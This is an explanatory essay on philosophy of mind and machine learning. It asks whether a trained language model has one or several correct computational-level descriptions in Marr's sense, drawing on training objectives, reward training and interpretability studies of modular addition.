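# Can one trained neural network have several correct computational-level descriptions?

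## What is a computational-level description of a trained network?

A computational-level description of a system is an account of what the system computes and why that computation suits its task. The term comes from a scheme for studying brains and machines that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in his book *Vision* (1982). Neuroscientists and philosophers have argued over the scheme ever since, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

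People describe what a language model does in different ways. They say that it minimizes its prediction error, computes a certain mathematical function, answers questions, or plays the character of a helpful assistant. Each of these could pass for a computational-level description in Marr's sense, and they don't obviously mean the same thing. To decide whether only one of them is correct or several can be correct of the same network at once, we need to know something about how the networks work and fairly exactly what Marr required of such a description.

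### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, called the context, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the context is "So long and thanks for", and an imagined model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

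The network gets from the context to these probabilities by arithmetic. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers, which multiply them by the network's weights and apply some simple fixed functions. The weights are adjustable numbers, and there are a great many of them: one model, Llama 3.1 405B, has about 405 billion. A single run from context to probabilities is a forward pass. Once training ends the weights stay as they are, and the trained network is then a fixed mapping, which Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, writes as

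$$p_\theta : \mathcal{V}^{\mathrm{Fin}} \longrightarrow \Delta(\mathcal{V})$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary of tokens, $\mathcal{V}^{\mathrm{Fin}}$ the set of finite token sequences, $\Delta(\mathcal{V})$ the set of probability distributions over $\mathcal{V}$, and $\theta$ the weights.

A forward pass outputs only probabilities. To produce text, a separate program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the network again, repeating until it draws a token that marks the end. The program can also sharpen the probabilities before each draw by lowering a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.95. The text a user reads therefore depends on both the network and a sampling rule that isn't part of its weights.

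A prompt is the text that someone supplies as the start of the context. A model can answer a question in the prompt just by predicting the next word. If the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and then "Darwin" once "Charles" is in the context. Jurafsky and Martin explain that prompting changes only the context and the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs), not the weights.

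### How training sets the weights

In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts each token of an enormous body of text, always with the true preceding tokens as its context. The score is cross-entropy, the average of minus the log of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. For a text of tokens $w_1, w_2, \ldots, w_{T+1}$,

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \ldots, w_t)$$

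If the text in the example continues with "all", the loss on that token is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, compared with about 2.53 if it continues with "that". Gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, a network that has only been pretrained.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, and Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three stages. Instruction tuning continues next-token prediction, with the same cross-entropy loss, on instructions paired with suitable responses. Preference alignment pushes the network toward responses that people, or another model, chose over alternatives. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems that have a clear right answer, in mathematics or logic for example, and reinforces outputs that reach it. The last two stages no longer score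 the network on how well it predicts existing text, so a finished assistant has been trained on more than one objective.

### Marr's cash register

Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand a device that processes information, and explained them with a supermarket cash register. The "what" of the computational level is the function the device computes, which for the register is addition. Addition maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, such as (3, 4) to 7, and has properties that do not depend on how the numbers are written or what procedure combines them.

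The "why" is the reason the register adds prices instead of, say, multiplying them. Marr found it in what shoppers consider fair billing. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase should not change its price (the rules for zero). The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier (commutativity), or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately (associativity). A customer who buys an item and returns it for a refund should have spent zero (inverses). Marr concluded that the operation is "defined uniquely by the constraints it has to satisfy".

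Strictly, the four rules don't quite single out addition. A register that cubed each price, summed the cubes and took the cube root would obey all four, and would charge about $4.50 for a $3 item and a $4 item together. A further rule would exclude it, for instance that raising one price by a dollar raises the bill by a dollar. This rule is easy to add, and Marr's account of cash registers still holds with it. But whether a set of constraints allows exactly one function has to be checked case by case, and anyone who hopes to show that a system has a single correct description will probably need constraints that do.

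Marr placed the level of representation and algorithm below the computational level. A cash register might use Arabic numerals, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when a sum exceeds nine, or it might work in binary. The lowest level is the hardware, which can differ even when the algorithm is the same, as when a child with a pencil follows the same steps as a register built from transistors.

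Marr's work on vision shows more plainly than the register that the "why" lies outside the device. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, discuss the theory of stereo vision that he developed with Tomaso Poggio. To judge depth, the brain has to work out which point in the left eye's image goes with which point in the right eye's. According to the theory, it computes a pairing in which each point has at most one partner and the offset between partners varies smoothly almost everywhere. This pairing is right because of facts about the world rather than anything in the two images. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and most surfaces are smooth. In a world of spiky objects, a brain that computed the same function (the same "what") would fail to match the points, because the "why" would no longer hold.

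Philosophers dispute how much belongs in each half, the "what" and the "why", but researchers who study neural networks have mostly kept both. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience (2024)* asks that a computational-level explanation specify what a network does and why the behavior occurs in its context, and warns that the same behavior can come from different underlying capacities. In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks (2024)*, the questions for this level include what a system is capable of and which objectives shaped it, and the capabilities could differ from the objectives. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) begin with the training objective, sensibly reasoning that people understand it better than the finished system's behavior because they wrote it.

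### One answer under four descriptions

Suppose a user types "What is 347 × 28?" and a language model without a calculator correctly replies 9716. According to *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, Llama 3 treats whole numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, while Qwen models process numbers one digit at a time. The reply therefore takes Llama 3 at least two forward passes and a Qwen model four.

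On the objective description, the network minimizes cross-entropy. Text that poses a multiplication problem and works through it usually ends in the right number, so a network that predicts such text well must put high probability on the tokens of 9716. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, use this same problem to argue that accurately predicting a worked solution requires understanding the algorithm for multiplying multi-digit numbers. The network predicts the next token (the "what") because training adjusted its weights to make those predictions good (the "why").

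The function description can be wide or narrow. In the wide version, the network computes $p_\theta$, the entire mapping from contexts to probabilities. This would be true whatever probabilities the network produced, so it doesn't explain why the network computes this function. In the narrow version, the network computes the product of two integers, at least on inputs like this one. This claim could be false. *Close enough?* reports that Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, got only 60.8% of the test problems right. The narrow version also has the kind of theory behind it that Marr wanted for addition, since the laws of arithmetic determine which number is the product.

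The network can also be described as answering questions. Under this description, it maps a question to a true and relevant answer, so 9716 and "Charles Darwin" are results of the same competence. 9716 is appropriate because somebody wanted to know the product. A paragraph on the history of multiplication might be quite probable as text but would still fail to answer the question. People disagree about what could make answering questions the network's own task, rather than just a use that people have for it.

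The character description comes from work at Anthropic. Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining produces a network that can simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. The user's question becomes a line in a dialogue, and the network continues the Assistant's part. In Anthropic's short public statement of this view, *persona selection model*, the user is talking to a character in a story that the AI generates. The "what" is to produce what the Assistant would say. The "why" is that a knowledgeable and helpful character, asked for 347 × 28, would give the right number.

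All four descriptions fit the answer 9716, but their differences are clearer if the reply is 9706. That reply is not an error relative to $p_\theta$, but it is an error in multiplication. It is also an error in question answering, as a polite refusal would be, even though a refusal isn't a product. Cross-entropy depends on the probabilities and not on which token the sampling program drew, and if the text being predicted contained the misprint 9706, a high probability for 9706 would give a lower loss. Under the character description, 9706 may be the right line for a schoolboy in a story who forgets to carry. Multiplication and question answering come closest to sharing a "what", because on this input both pair the same question with the same number, but the "why" is a law of arithmetic for multiplication and a person's need for question answering.

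### Pluralism and monism

Pluralism is the view that several different computational-level descriptions of one system can be correct at the same time. Monism is the view that only one can. Two wordings of the same description, such as "multiplies 347 by 28" and "returns the product of 347 and 28", don't support pluralism. Neither does a network that had one correct description before some extra training and another afterwards. "Correct" also has to mean more than "useful", because a monist can use all four descriptions as rules of thumb and still hold that only one of them is true.

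Monists can also accept all three of Marr's levels; they disagree with pluralists only about the top one. An algorithm produces the reply 9716 and chips run that algorithm, but describing either adds to the computational theory without competing with it. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that each level contributes something to understanding a mechanism that the others don't. Whether an adding machine uses Arabic, Roman or binary numerals, for example, is a question for the algorithmic level, and the answer doesn't affect the claim that the machine adds.

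Pluralism concerns the possibility that one physical system has many computational descriptions. *Grounded Computation & Consciousness* (2024) distinguishes this from the fact that many physical systems can carry out the same computation. Pluralism is also narrower than the "explanatory pluralism" of *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), which challenges the assumption that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Someone could agree that there are many good ways to divide a network and still think that it has only one computational theory.

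Marr's argument, with the repair, shows that one set of constraints picks out one operation. It leaves open whether a single device can be subject to several sets of constraints, so his remark about uniqueness doesn't establish monism, though it sounds monist. A language model, for example, might be subject to separate constraints from the statistics of text, the laws of arithmetic, the wishes of a user and the traits of a character.

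People have different reasons for thinking that a trained network can have several correct computational-level descriptions, and these reasons lead to different kinds of pluralism. One possible reason is that the descriptions explain different facts. When a network multiplies 347 by 28, the training objective might explain how the weights came to favor correct answers, multiplication might explain why swapping the two numbers leaves the answer the same, and the Assistant's character might explain why the answer comes in a courteous sentence. Explanations of separate facts need not compete, and these would be correct no matter who was asking. A monist will ask whether a computational theory should explain all of these facts.

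The descriptions could also be nested. The network predicts text by producing what the Assistant would say, the Assistant answers the question, and answering this question means multiplying. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* similarly describes mechanisms within mechanisms. But nesting may weaken the pluralist's case. If multiplying is *how* the network answers the question, a monist can treat it as part of the algorithm and keep a single computational-level description.

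Perspectivalism is the view that a system's function depends partly on the explanatory interests of those who study it. An engineer watching a training run and a shopkeeper checking an invoice could then describe the same network differently and both be right, each relative to a purpose. The view easily allows several correct descriptions, but there may then be no fact, independent of anyone's interests, about which one gives the network's computation.

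## Is minimizing prediction error what the network does?

The objective description has one clear advantage over the other three, which is that engineers know a language model's training objective because they wrote it. A psychologist, by contrast, must guess what human memory is for and then test the guess.

### From the objective to the behavior

In *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), the psychologist John Anderson described rational analysis, a way to use this kind of knowledge. The analyst specifies a system's goal, the environment in which it pursues that goal, and the limits on its computing power. The analyst then works out the best behavior under those conditions and predicts that the real system comes close to it. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues applied the method to language models. In their analysis, the goal is to predict the next word,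 the environment is text from the Internet, and the limits are those of the network's architecture.

Comparing a system with the ideal solution can be informative even if the system isn't optimal. Ku and colleagues point out that researchers can use departures from the ideal to identify which behavior needs an explanation at the algorithmic level. For instance, GPT-4's probability judgments violate simple identities of probability theory, as people's do.

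Rational analysis earned its credit with language models by leading to odd predictions that turned out to be right. One of them concerns shift ciphers, in which the writer replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, called rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Decoding is mechanical and every coded message has exactly one answer, so it shouldn't matter whether the answer is something people are likely to write. McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would matter, and they derived this from Bayes' rule:

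$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \;\propto\; P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\, P(\text{output})$$

Here P(output) is the probability of the answer as a piece of text, and P(input | output) is the probability of the coded message if that answer is the right one. For a perfect decoder, P(input | output) is zero for every answer except the correct one, so P(output) makes no difference. A network's estimates are never that exact, so P(output) can affect its answer. Suppose a coded word decodes to "chanted", and the network gives the message a probability of 0.9 if the word is "chanted" and 0.05 if it is "changed". If "changed" is a hundred times more probable in that sentence, the product of the two probabilities is more than five times as large for the wrong word. GPT-4 made this mistake in a sentence about names that a crowd chanted for security reasons.

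In a footnote, McCoy and colleagues place their analysis at Marr's computational level. On this analysis, a network that predicts well should behave as if it combined the two factors, whatever mechanism it uses. They do not claim that the network contains separate estimates of the factors.

The journal version of the study, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, covered five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0) and 11 tasks. To vary the probability of the correct answer, the researchers took sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with unlikely ones, and finally shuffled the result. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" ended up as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4's accuracy fell steeply between the natural sentences and the shuffled ones:

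| Task | Natural sentence as answer | Shuffled words as answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin, a children's code | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

Task frequency also mattered. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common shifts online, but fewer than 3% with any other shift, although the procedure is the same for all of them. When it failed at a rare shift, it sometimes produced a famous quotation, such as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. Based on the Bayesian analysis, we would expect this from a network that can extract almost no information from the input and falls back on what is probable in general.

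The models scored close to 100% on a spelling test, so reading tokens rather than letters probably doesn't explain the results. McCoy and colleagues raise a more serious limit on the evidence. Any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of its output, and any statistical learner would probably do better on frequent tasks. So the results are good evidence that the statistics of text shaped these models, but they don't show that cross-entropy was the objective responsible. McCoy and colleagues also left out post-training, reasoning that pretraining takes up most of the training.

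### Reasoning models and newer tests

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the same tasks. It did much better than the older models but, like them, it was more accurate on more probable text. On the rot-13 task its accuracy ranged from 92% for the most probable sentences down to 47% for the least probable.

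The effect of task frequency had become harder to find. o1 scored 99.9% when it formed acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare task, and 100% when it used first letters, but it used far more tokens on the rare version. To find a difference in sorting accuracy, the researchers had to use lists in which every word began with *i*, and o1 then did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. McCoy and colleagues concluded that this kind of analysis has to consider every type of optimization that developers applied to a system, so considering only next-word prediction is not enough.

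Current models leave much less room for such tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on problems that most people find easy. In the category that covers arithmetic, sorting and editing strings of letters, the models got 98% of the original problems right on average. About three-quarters of the wrong answers in the whole exam came from misreading images. In another 8% or so, a model solved the well-known version of a puzzle whose details had been changed, or accepted a false premise. These mistakes look rather like reading "changed" for "chanted", but the exam did not vary the probability of the correct answer while keeping the task the same, so it can't show that probability caused them. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) returns to shift ciphers, but uses coded text that contains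 no real evidence for any particular shift, so the model's answer should reveal which shift it favors beforehand.

High scores on mechanical tasks don't refute the objective description. An ideal predictor would decode every cipher correctly, because P(input | output) would settle the answer. The Bayesian analysis therefore fits both GPT-4's failures and its successors' high scores, which makes it less testable than it seemed in 2023. It still predicts that when a network makes mistakes on a mechanical task, they will lean toward text that people are likely to write.

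### What cross-entropy determines

How much does the objective tell us about the ideal predictor? Let *P* be the distribution of the training text, so that *P*(*w* | *c*) is the probability that token *w* follows context *c*. Adding and subtracting log *P* inside the expected cross-entropy splits it into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[-\sum_w P(w \mid c)\log p_\theta(w \mid c)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[-\sum_w P(w \mid c)\log P(w \mid c)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\sum_w P(w \mid c)\log\frac{P(w \mid c)}{p_\theta(w \mid c)}\Big]$$

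The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(P \,\|\, p_\theta)$, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from those of the text. Suppose writers continue some context with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%. The entropy is about 0.611. A network that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a cross-entropy of about 0.693, and the difference of 0.082 is the divergence.

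Changing the weights changes only the divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The ideal predictor in the example therefore gives "tea" a probability of exactly 0.7. Marr wanted his constraints on the cash register to yield a unique answer like this one, and a monist might hope to build on it.

But the answer is unique only for contexts that occur in the text. A context with zero probability under *P* contributes nothing to either term, so two networks could continue it differently and still have the same loss. Rare contexts contribute very little, which is probably part of why GPT-4 has trouble with unusual shifts. Users of a chat assistant constantly write prompts that don't appear in its training text. The network's response to them depends on how it generalizes, which the loss function alone doesn't determine.

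There is also some doubt about what *P* is. If it is the training text, most long contexts occur exactly once, and the network with the lowest possible loss is one that has memorized which token came next each time, which no developer wants. If *P* is instead the wider process by which people write, it covers many contexts that nobody has written yet, but no engineer has specified that distribution. This weakens the claim that we know the objective exactly. Engineers know the formula and the sample of text exactly, but they can only estimate the distribution that determines the ideal predictor in rational analysis.

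### The training process and the trained network

Many people would raise a simpler objection to the objective description, which is that a trained network doesn't minimize anything. Gradient descent lowered the loss during training, which ended before any user typed "What is 347 × 28?". Nobody could calculate a loss at that moment, because there is no true next token to compare with the prediction.

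This objection affects how one applies Marr's levels. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, used them to describe DQN, a program that learns to play Atari video games. They put the goal of maximizing reward at the computational level, the learning rule at the algorithmic level, and the neural network only at the implementation level. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, reply that this is an analysis of the learning process. They consider it independent of the question of what the network represents and which algorithms it has learned.

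Davies and Khakzar seem right that there are two systems here. The training process includes the text, the optimizer and the changing weights, and it lowers cross-entropy, though not to the minimum. The trained network is one product of that process. If "minimizes cross-entropy" is correct only of the training process, and "multiplies" only of the trained network, the pair doesn't support pluralism, which needs two correct descriptions of the same system. Hamrick and Mohamed would probably not object. They give DQN's image-processing component a different computational goal from that of the whole program, and they mention a proposal by Poggio, Marr's collaborator on stereo vision, to make learning a separate level.

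A defender of the objective description can drop the word "minimizes" and say only that the network predicts text well because training shaped it to. That reason lies outside the network, but this is not an objection, because the rules of fair billing that explain why a cash register adds also lie outside the register.

The comparison is imperfect because fair billing constrains every sale the register makes, while the cross-entropy loss applied to the network only during training. A person who asks for 347 × 28 today wants the right number and doesn't care how probable the reply is as text. If a computational theory has to explain why the computation suits its present task, the training objective may explain only how the network came to perform that computation. The amended description stands if a history of selection is enough, as some philosophers hold for the organs of animals.

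Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, accepts the history but objects to what people infer from it. Alexander thinks that calling an AI "just a next-token predictor" confuses levels of optimization, like saying that a person doing arithmetic is really trying to reproduce because evolution shaped human brains for reproduction. In the essay's most telling example, the network's task plainly is to predict a token. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, and found that it represents quantities such as the current character count as positions along curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves. One could not infer this method from the formula for cross-entropy.

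Even two networks with the same objective and very similar outputs can work differently inside. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) gave small versions of GPT-2 and Pythia about 3,000 sentences without their last words, and looked at the probabilities the networks assigned to endings that people had supplied. The two networks' final probabilities had a correlation of 0.92. The researchers then converted each layer's activations into provisional predictions. In Pythia the probabilities of the endings rose gradually from layer to layer, while in GPT-2 they changed sharply just before the output.

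Findings like these show that the objective is a very incomplete account of a network, but it could still be the right computational-level description, because winding curves and layers belong to Marr's algorithmic level. Matthew Kelly makes the same distinction in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, accepting that next-token prediction is the computational task but arguing that a theory of the algorithm is missing. Kelly compares the usual description of language models to saying that a river is just gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain why the river formed the channels it did.

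Multiplication is harder to classify. Alexander places it below prediction, as one of the things that prediction brought about. A monist who favors the objective description would like to treat it as part of the algorithm. But unlike a rotating curve, multiplication has its own "what" and "why", so the monist needs a further reason for treating it that way.

### When the objective is a reward

The later stages of post-training replace cross-entropy with a reward, which is one reason some people think post-training gives the network a new function.

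Stephen Downes (2026) reports a chess example from Garrin McGoldrick that illustrates the difference. One program outputs the move that a grandmaster would most likely play. A second program has learned from its own exploratory games as well as from grandmasters' games, and outputs the move most likely to win. Both produce a next move, but McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second program a next-move predictor.

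Preference alignment often falls somewhere between these two programs, because developers commonly combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from the earlier network. Let *x* be a prompt, *y* a complete response and *r*(*x*, *y*) its reward. Let π_ref(*y* | *x*) be the probability that a frozen copy of the network from before this stage (in the simplest case, the base model) gives to the response, and π(*y* | *x*) the probability under the network in training. Training then tries to maximize

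$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

with *Z*(*x*) chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r* = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log *Z*. Putting this in place of *r* in the expression for *J*, the terms in π_ref cancel, and what remains is

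$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, D\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

Since *Z*(*x*) doesn't depend on π, the best network is π*, which makes the divergence zero. Suppose the earlier network answers 9716 with probability 0.6 and 9706 with probability 0.4, and that the right product, 9716, earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. With β = 0.5, the exponential multiplies the weight of 9716 by e², or about 7.39, and its probability rises to about 0.92.

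The formula for π* is also an instance of Bayes' rule. The prior is π_ref, treated as a prediction of which response will follow the prompt. The evidence is approval from a hypothetical judge, who approves a response with probability exp((*r* − *r*_max)/β), where *r*_max is the highest possible reward. The probability of a response given approval is proportional to π_ref · exp(*r*/β), so it equals π*. In the example, the judge always approves 9716 and approves 9706 about 13.5% of the time, so conditioning on approval raises the probability of 9716 from 0.6 to the same 0.92.

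An optimal network therefore fits two descriptions of its objective. It maximizes reward while staying close to the earlier network, and it predicts the text that would follow if a judge had approved it.

This is a fairly thin kind of pluralism, because both descriptions specify π* as the "what" and differ only in the "why". The Bayesian version is also available for any bounded reward, and developers choose β for practical reasons. Unless some real person or event approves responses at the rates in the formula, the judge is a mathematical convenience, and a prediction about that judge isn't a prediction about anything in the world. Someone who wants the "why" to state the developers' aim will prefer the reward description. Still, the Bayesian version makes it easy to see why this kind of post-training preserves so much of the earlier network. If two responses earn equal rewards, their relative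 probabilities don't change.

The two versions match exactly only at the optimum, which real networks don't reach. Pretraining lowers *D*(*P* ‖ *p*), where the network's distribution comes second, while reward training with the penalty lowers *D*(π ‖ π*), where it comes first. *D*(*P* ‖ *p*) is large when the network gives almost no probability to something people do write. *D*(π ‖ π*) is large when the network often produces something that π* makes rare, but it increases less when the network leaves out some good responses. A real network trained on reward could therefore produce a narrower range of responses than one trained by cross-entropy to predict approved text. "Predicts approved responses" would then describe it less accurately than "earns approval".

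### Without the penalty

Some recent reasoning models are trained with β set to zero. DAPO, a training recipe from 2025, removed the penalty because a model that learns to write long chains of thought moves far from its starting point anyway. The objective is then the average reward, and it no longer has a unique optimum. If a program checks only the final number, then "9716", a courteous sentence ending in 9716 and a page of gibberish ending in 9716 all earn the same reward, so a network that always wrote the gibberish would score as well as any other.

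Setting β to zero is different from making it very small. As β shrinks, π* approaches the earlier network's distribution restricted to the responses with the highest reward. The courteous sentence keeps its advantage over the gibberish because the earlier network assigned it a higher probability. At exactly zero, π_ref drops out, so nothing favors the courteous sentence and the Bayesian description no longer follows from the objective.

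In practice, a network may keep giving well-behaved responses anyway. Training starts from the earlier network's weights and reinforces only responses that the network itself produces, so a strange response that it never produces can't become common. Pretraining then still influences the responses through the training process, even though the current objective doesn't favor them.

The results on o1 may be an example of this. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests that o1's abilities probably depend on maximizing reward, not only on minimizing prediction error, but OpenAI has not published the details and may have used a penalty. If it didn't, o1's better accuracy on natural sentences is left over from pretraining. The reward would not have encouraged it, because a program that checks answers gives the same score for decoding a shuffled sentence as for a natural one.

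## Which function does a trained network compute, and how can anyone tell?

A training objective leaves much about the trained network undetermined, so anyone who wants to know what a particular network computes has to examine the network itself. The function description specifies the mathematical function that maps that network's inputs to its outputs.

### The function and the gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, makes a mathematical function the core of a computational theory. Egan's leading example is a filter from Marr's account of early vision. The filter receives the light intensity at each point of the retinal image and computes

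$$F(I) = \nabla^2 (G * I)$$

where $I$ is the array of intensities. Convolving $I$ with the Gaussian $G$ blurs the image slightly, and the Laplacian $\nabla^2$ adds up the second derivatives of the blurred image. The result changes sign where the intensity changes most sharply.

Vision scientists also say that the filter helps to detect the edges of objects, a kind of description that Egan calls a gloss. The filter would compute the same function in a world where light behaved differently, or in an auditory system. In one of Egan's thought experiments, an exact copy of a visual mechanism exists on a planet where its states track shadows instead of edges. Textbooks for the two planets would describe the mechanisms differently, but both mechanisms compute the same function by the same algorithm.

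This view keeps Marr's "why", because Egan's theory includes facts about the normal environment, such as that sharp changes of intensity at several scales usually mark a physical boundary. These facts explain why computing *F* helps an animal to see, and they don't require the filter's states to have a meaning.

Suppose a network adds two numbers modulo 12, keeping the remainder after division by 12. Given 9 and 7, it returns 4. One user takes this to mean that seven hours after nine o'clock is four o'clock. A musician who numbers the notes starting with C as 0 takes it to mean that seven semitones above A is E. On Egan's view, these are two glosses on one computation, so having both doesn't support pluralism. For a language model, "answers questions" and "plays the Assistant" would probably be glosses too, while the statistics of text could be part of the theory, as facts about the network's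 environment.

In *Marr's Levels and Ontology*, Drayson contrasts Egan's reading of Marr with that of Muhammad Ali Khalidi, who thinks the computational level describes a cognitive task in terms of what the states are about. Khalidi replied that a state's history and environment give it a determinate content, which a scientific classification should respect. If so, a network for telling the time and one for transposing music might have different computational theories even if their weights were identical. Egan's view is easier to reconcile with monism, provided there is only one mathematical function to find.

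### From the weights to a simpler function

Anyone who has a trained network's weights has the exact function $p_\theta$ it computes and can evaluate it on any context. But a list of a few hundred billion weights doesn't explain why the network continues "347 × 28" with 9716. Davies and Khakzar point out that without some interpretation, Marr's levels apply to a trained network only trivially, with its activations as the representations and the forward pass as the algorithm.

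Researchers therefore look for a simpler function that they already understand. In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and Neural Mechanisms*, Egan argues that identifying a familiar function, such as vector subtraction, is explanatory for two reasons. It unifies what would otherwise be a miscellaneous list of inputs and outputs, and it lets researchers predict outputs for inputs that nobody has tried.

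In the best-known example, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorized those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

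Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the network did it. It places each number on a circle, as on a clock face with 113 hours, and adds numbers by adding angles. In fact it uses several circles. On the circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the network stores the sine and cosine of that angle. If *u* is the angle for *a* and *v* the angle for *b*, the middle part of the network combines these values with the trigonometric identity

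$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u \cos v - \sin u \sin v$$

and the matching identity for the sine. The last part gives each candidate answer *c* a score, or logit, of approximately

$$Q(a,b,c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

where each $\alpha_k$ is a fitted constant. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, so that the highest logit gets the highest probability.

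For example, 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113, so every cosine in the sum equals 1 when *c* = 37. A single frequency would barely separate 37 from some wrong answers. The cosine for 45 is 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. With equal weights on all five frequencies, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4.

This formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance dropped to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly. So the evidence for addition includes both the network's correct answers and the structure that produces them.

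### Two ways to add

Other networks add differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. A standard transformer used the method just described, which they named the Clock. Another, whose attention mechanism they had replaced with a constant, used a method they named the Pizza.

The Pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but it then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, so the network can find the sum by determining which line the midpoint is nearest to. The method has a weakness. If the two inputs lie almost opposite each other, their midpoint falls near the center, where all the lines meet. For a single circle the two sets of logits are

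$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where $w_k$ is now $2\pi k/59$. The extra factor depends on how far apart the inputs are. With *k* = 1, the Clock gives the correct answer 31 a logit of 1 for both 15 + 16 and 30 + 1. The Pizza gives it 0.999 for 15 + 16 and only 0.027 for 30 + 1.

Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the architecture could switch a network from one method to the other. In Marr's terms, this looks like one function with two algorithms, like two cash registers that add, one in Arabic numerals and the other in binary. But the number of algorithms depends on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out the same, more abstract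 procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

### Are the errors part of the function?

Suppose a network trained to add modulo 113 gets three of the 12,769 input pairs wrong. We could describe it as adding with three errors, or as flawlessly computing a different function that agrees with addition on all but those three pairs.

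Egan allows for several kinds of error, and the first two don't fit this case. First, a visual system may mistake a shadow for an edge while its filter computes its usual function, but this is an error only relative to the gloss. Second, a device may malfunction, but here the chips ran the weights correctly. The third kind comes from idealization. No finite device can add all the integers, so "it adds" always describes a competence that the device displays imperfectly. Idealization would help with ordinary multiplication in a language model, where the possible inputs are unlimited, but it helps less when there are 12,769 inputs and someone can check them all.

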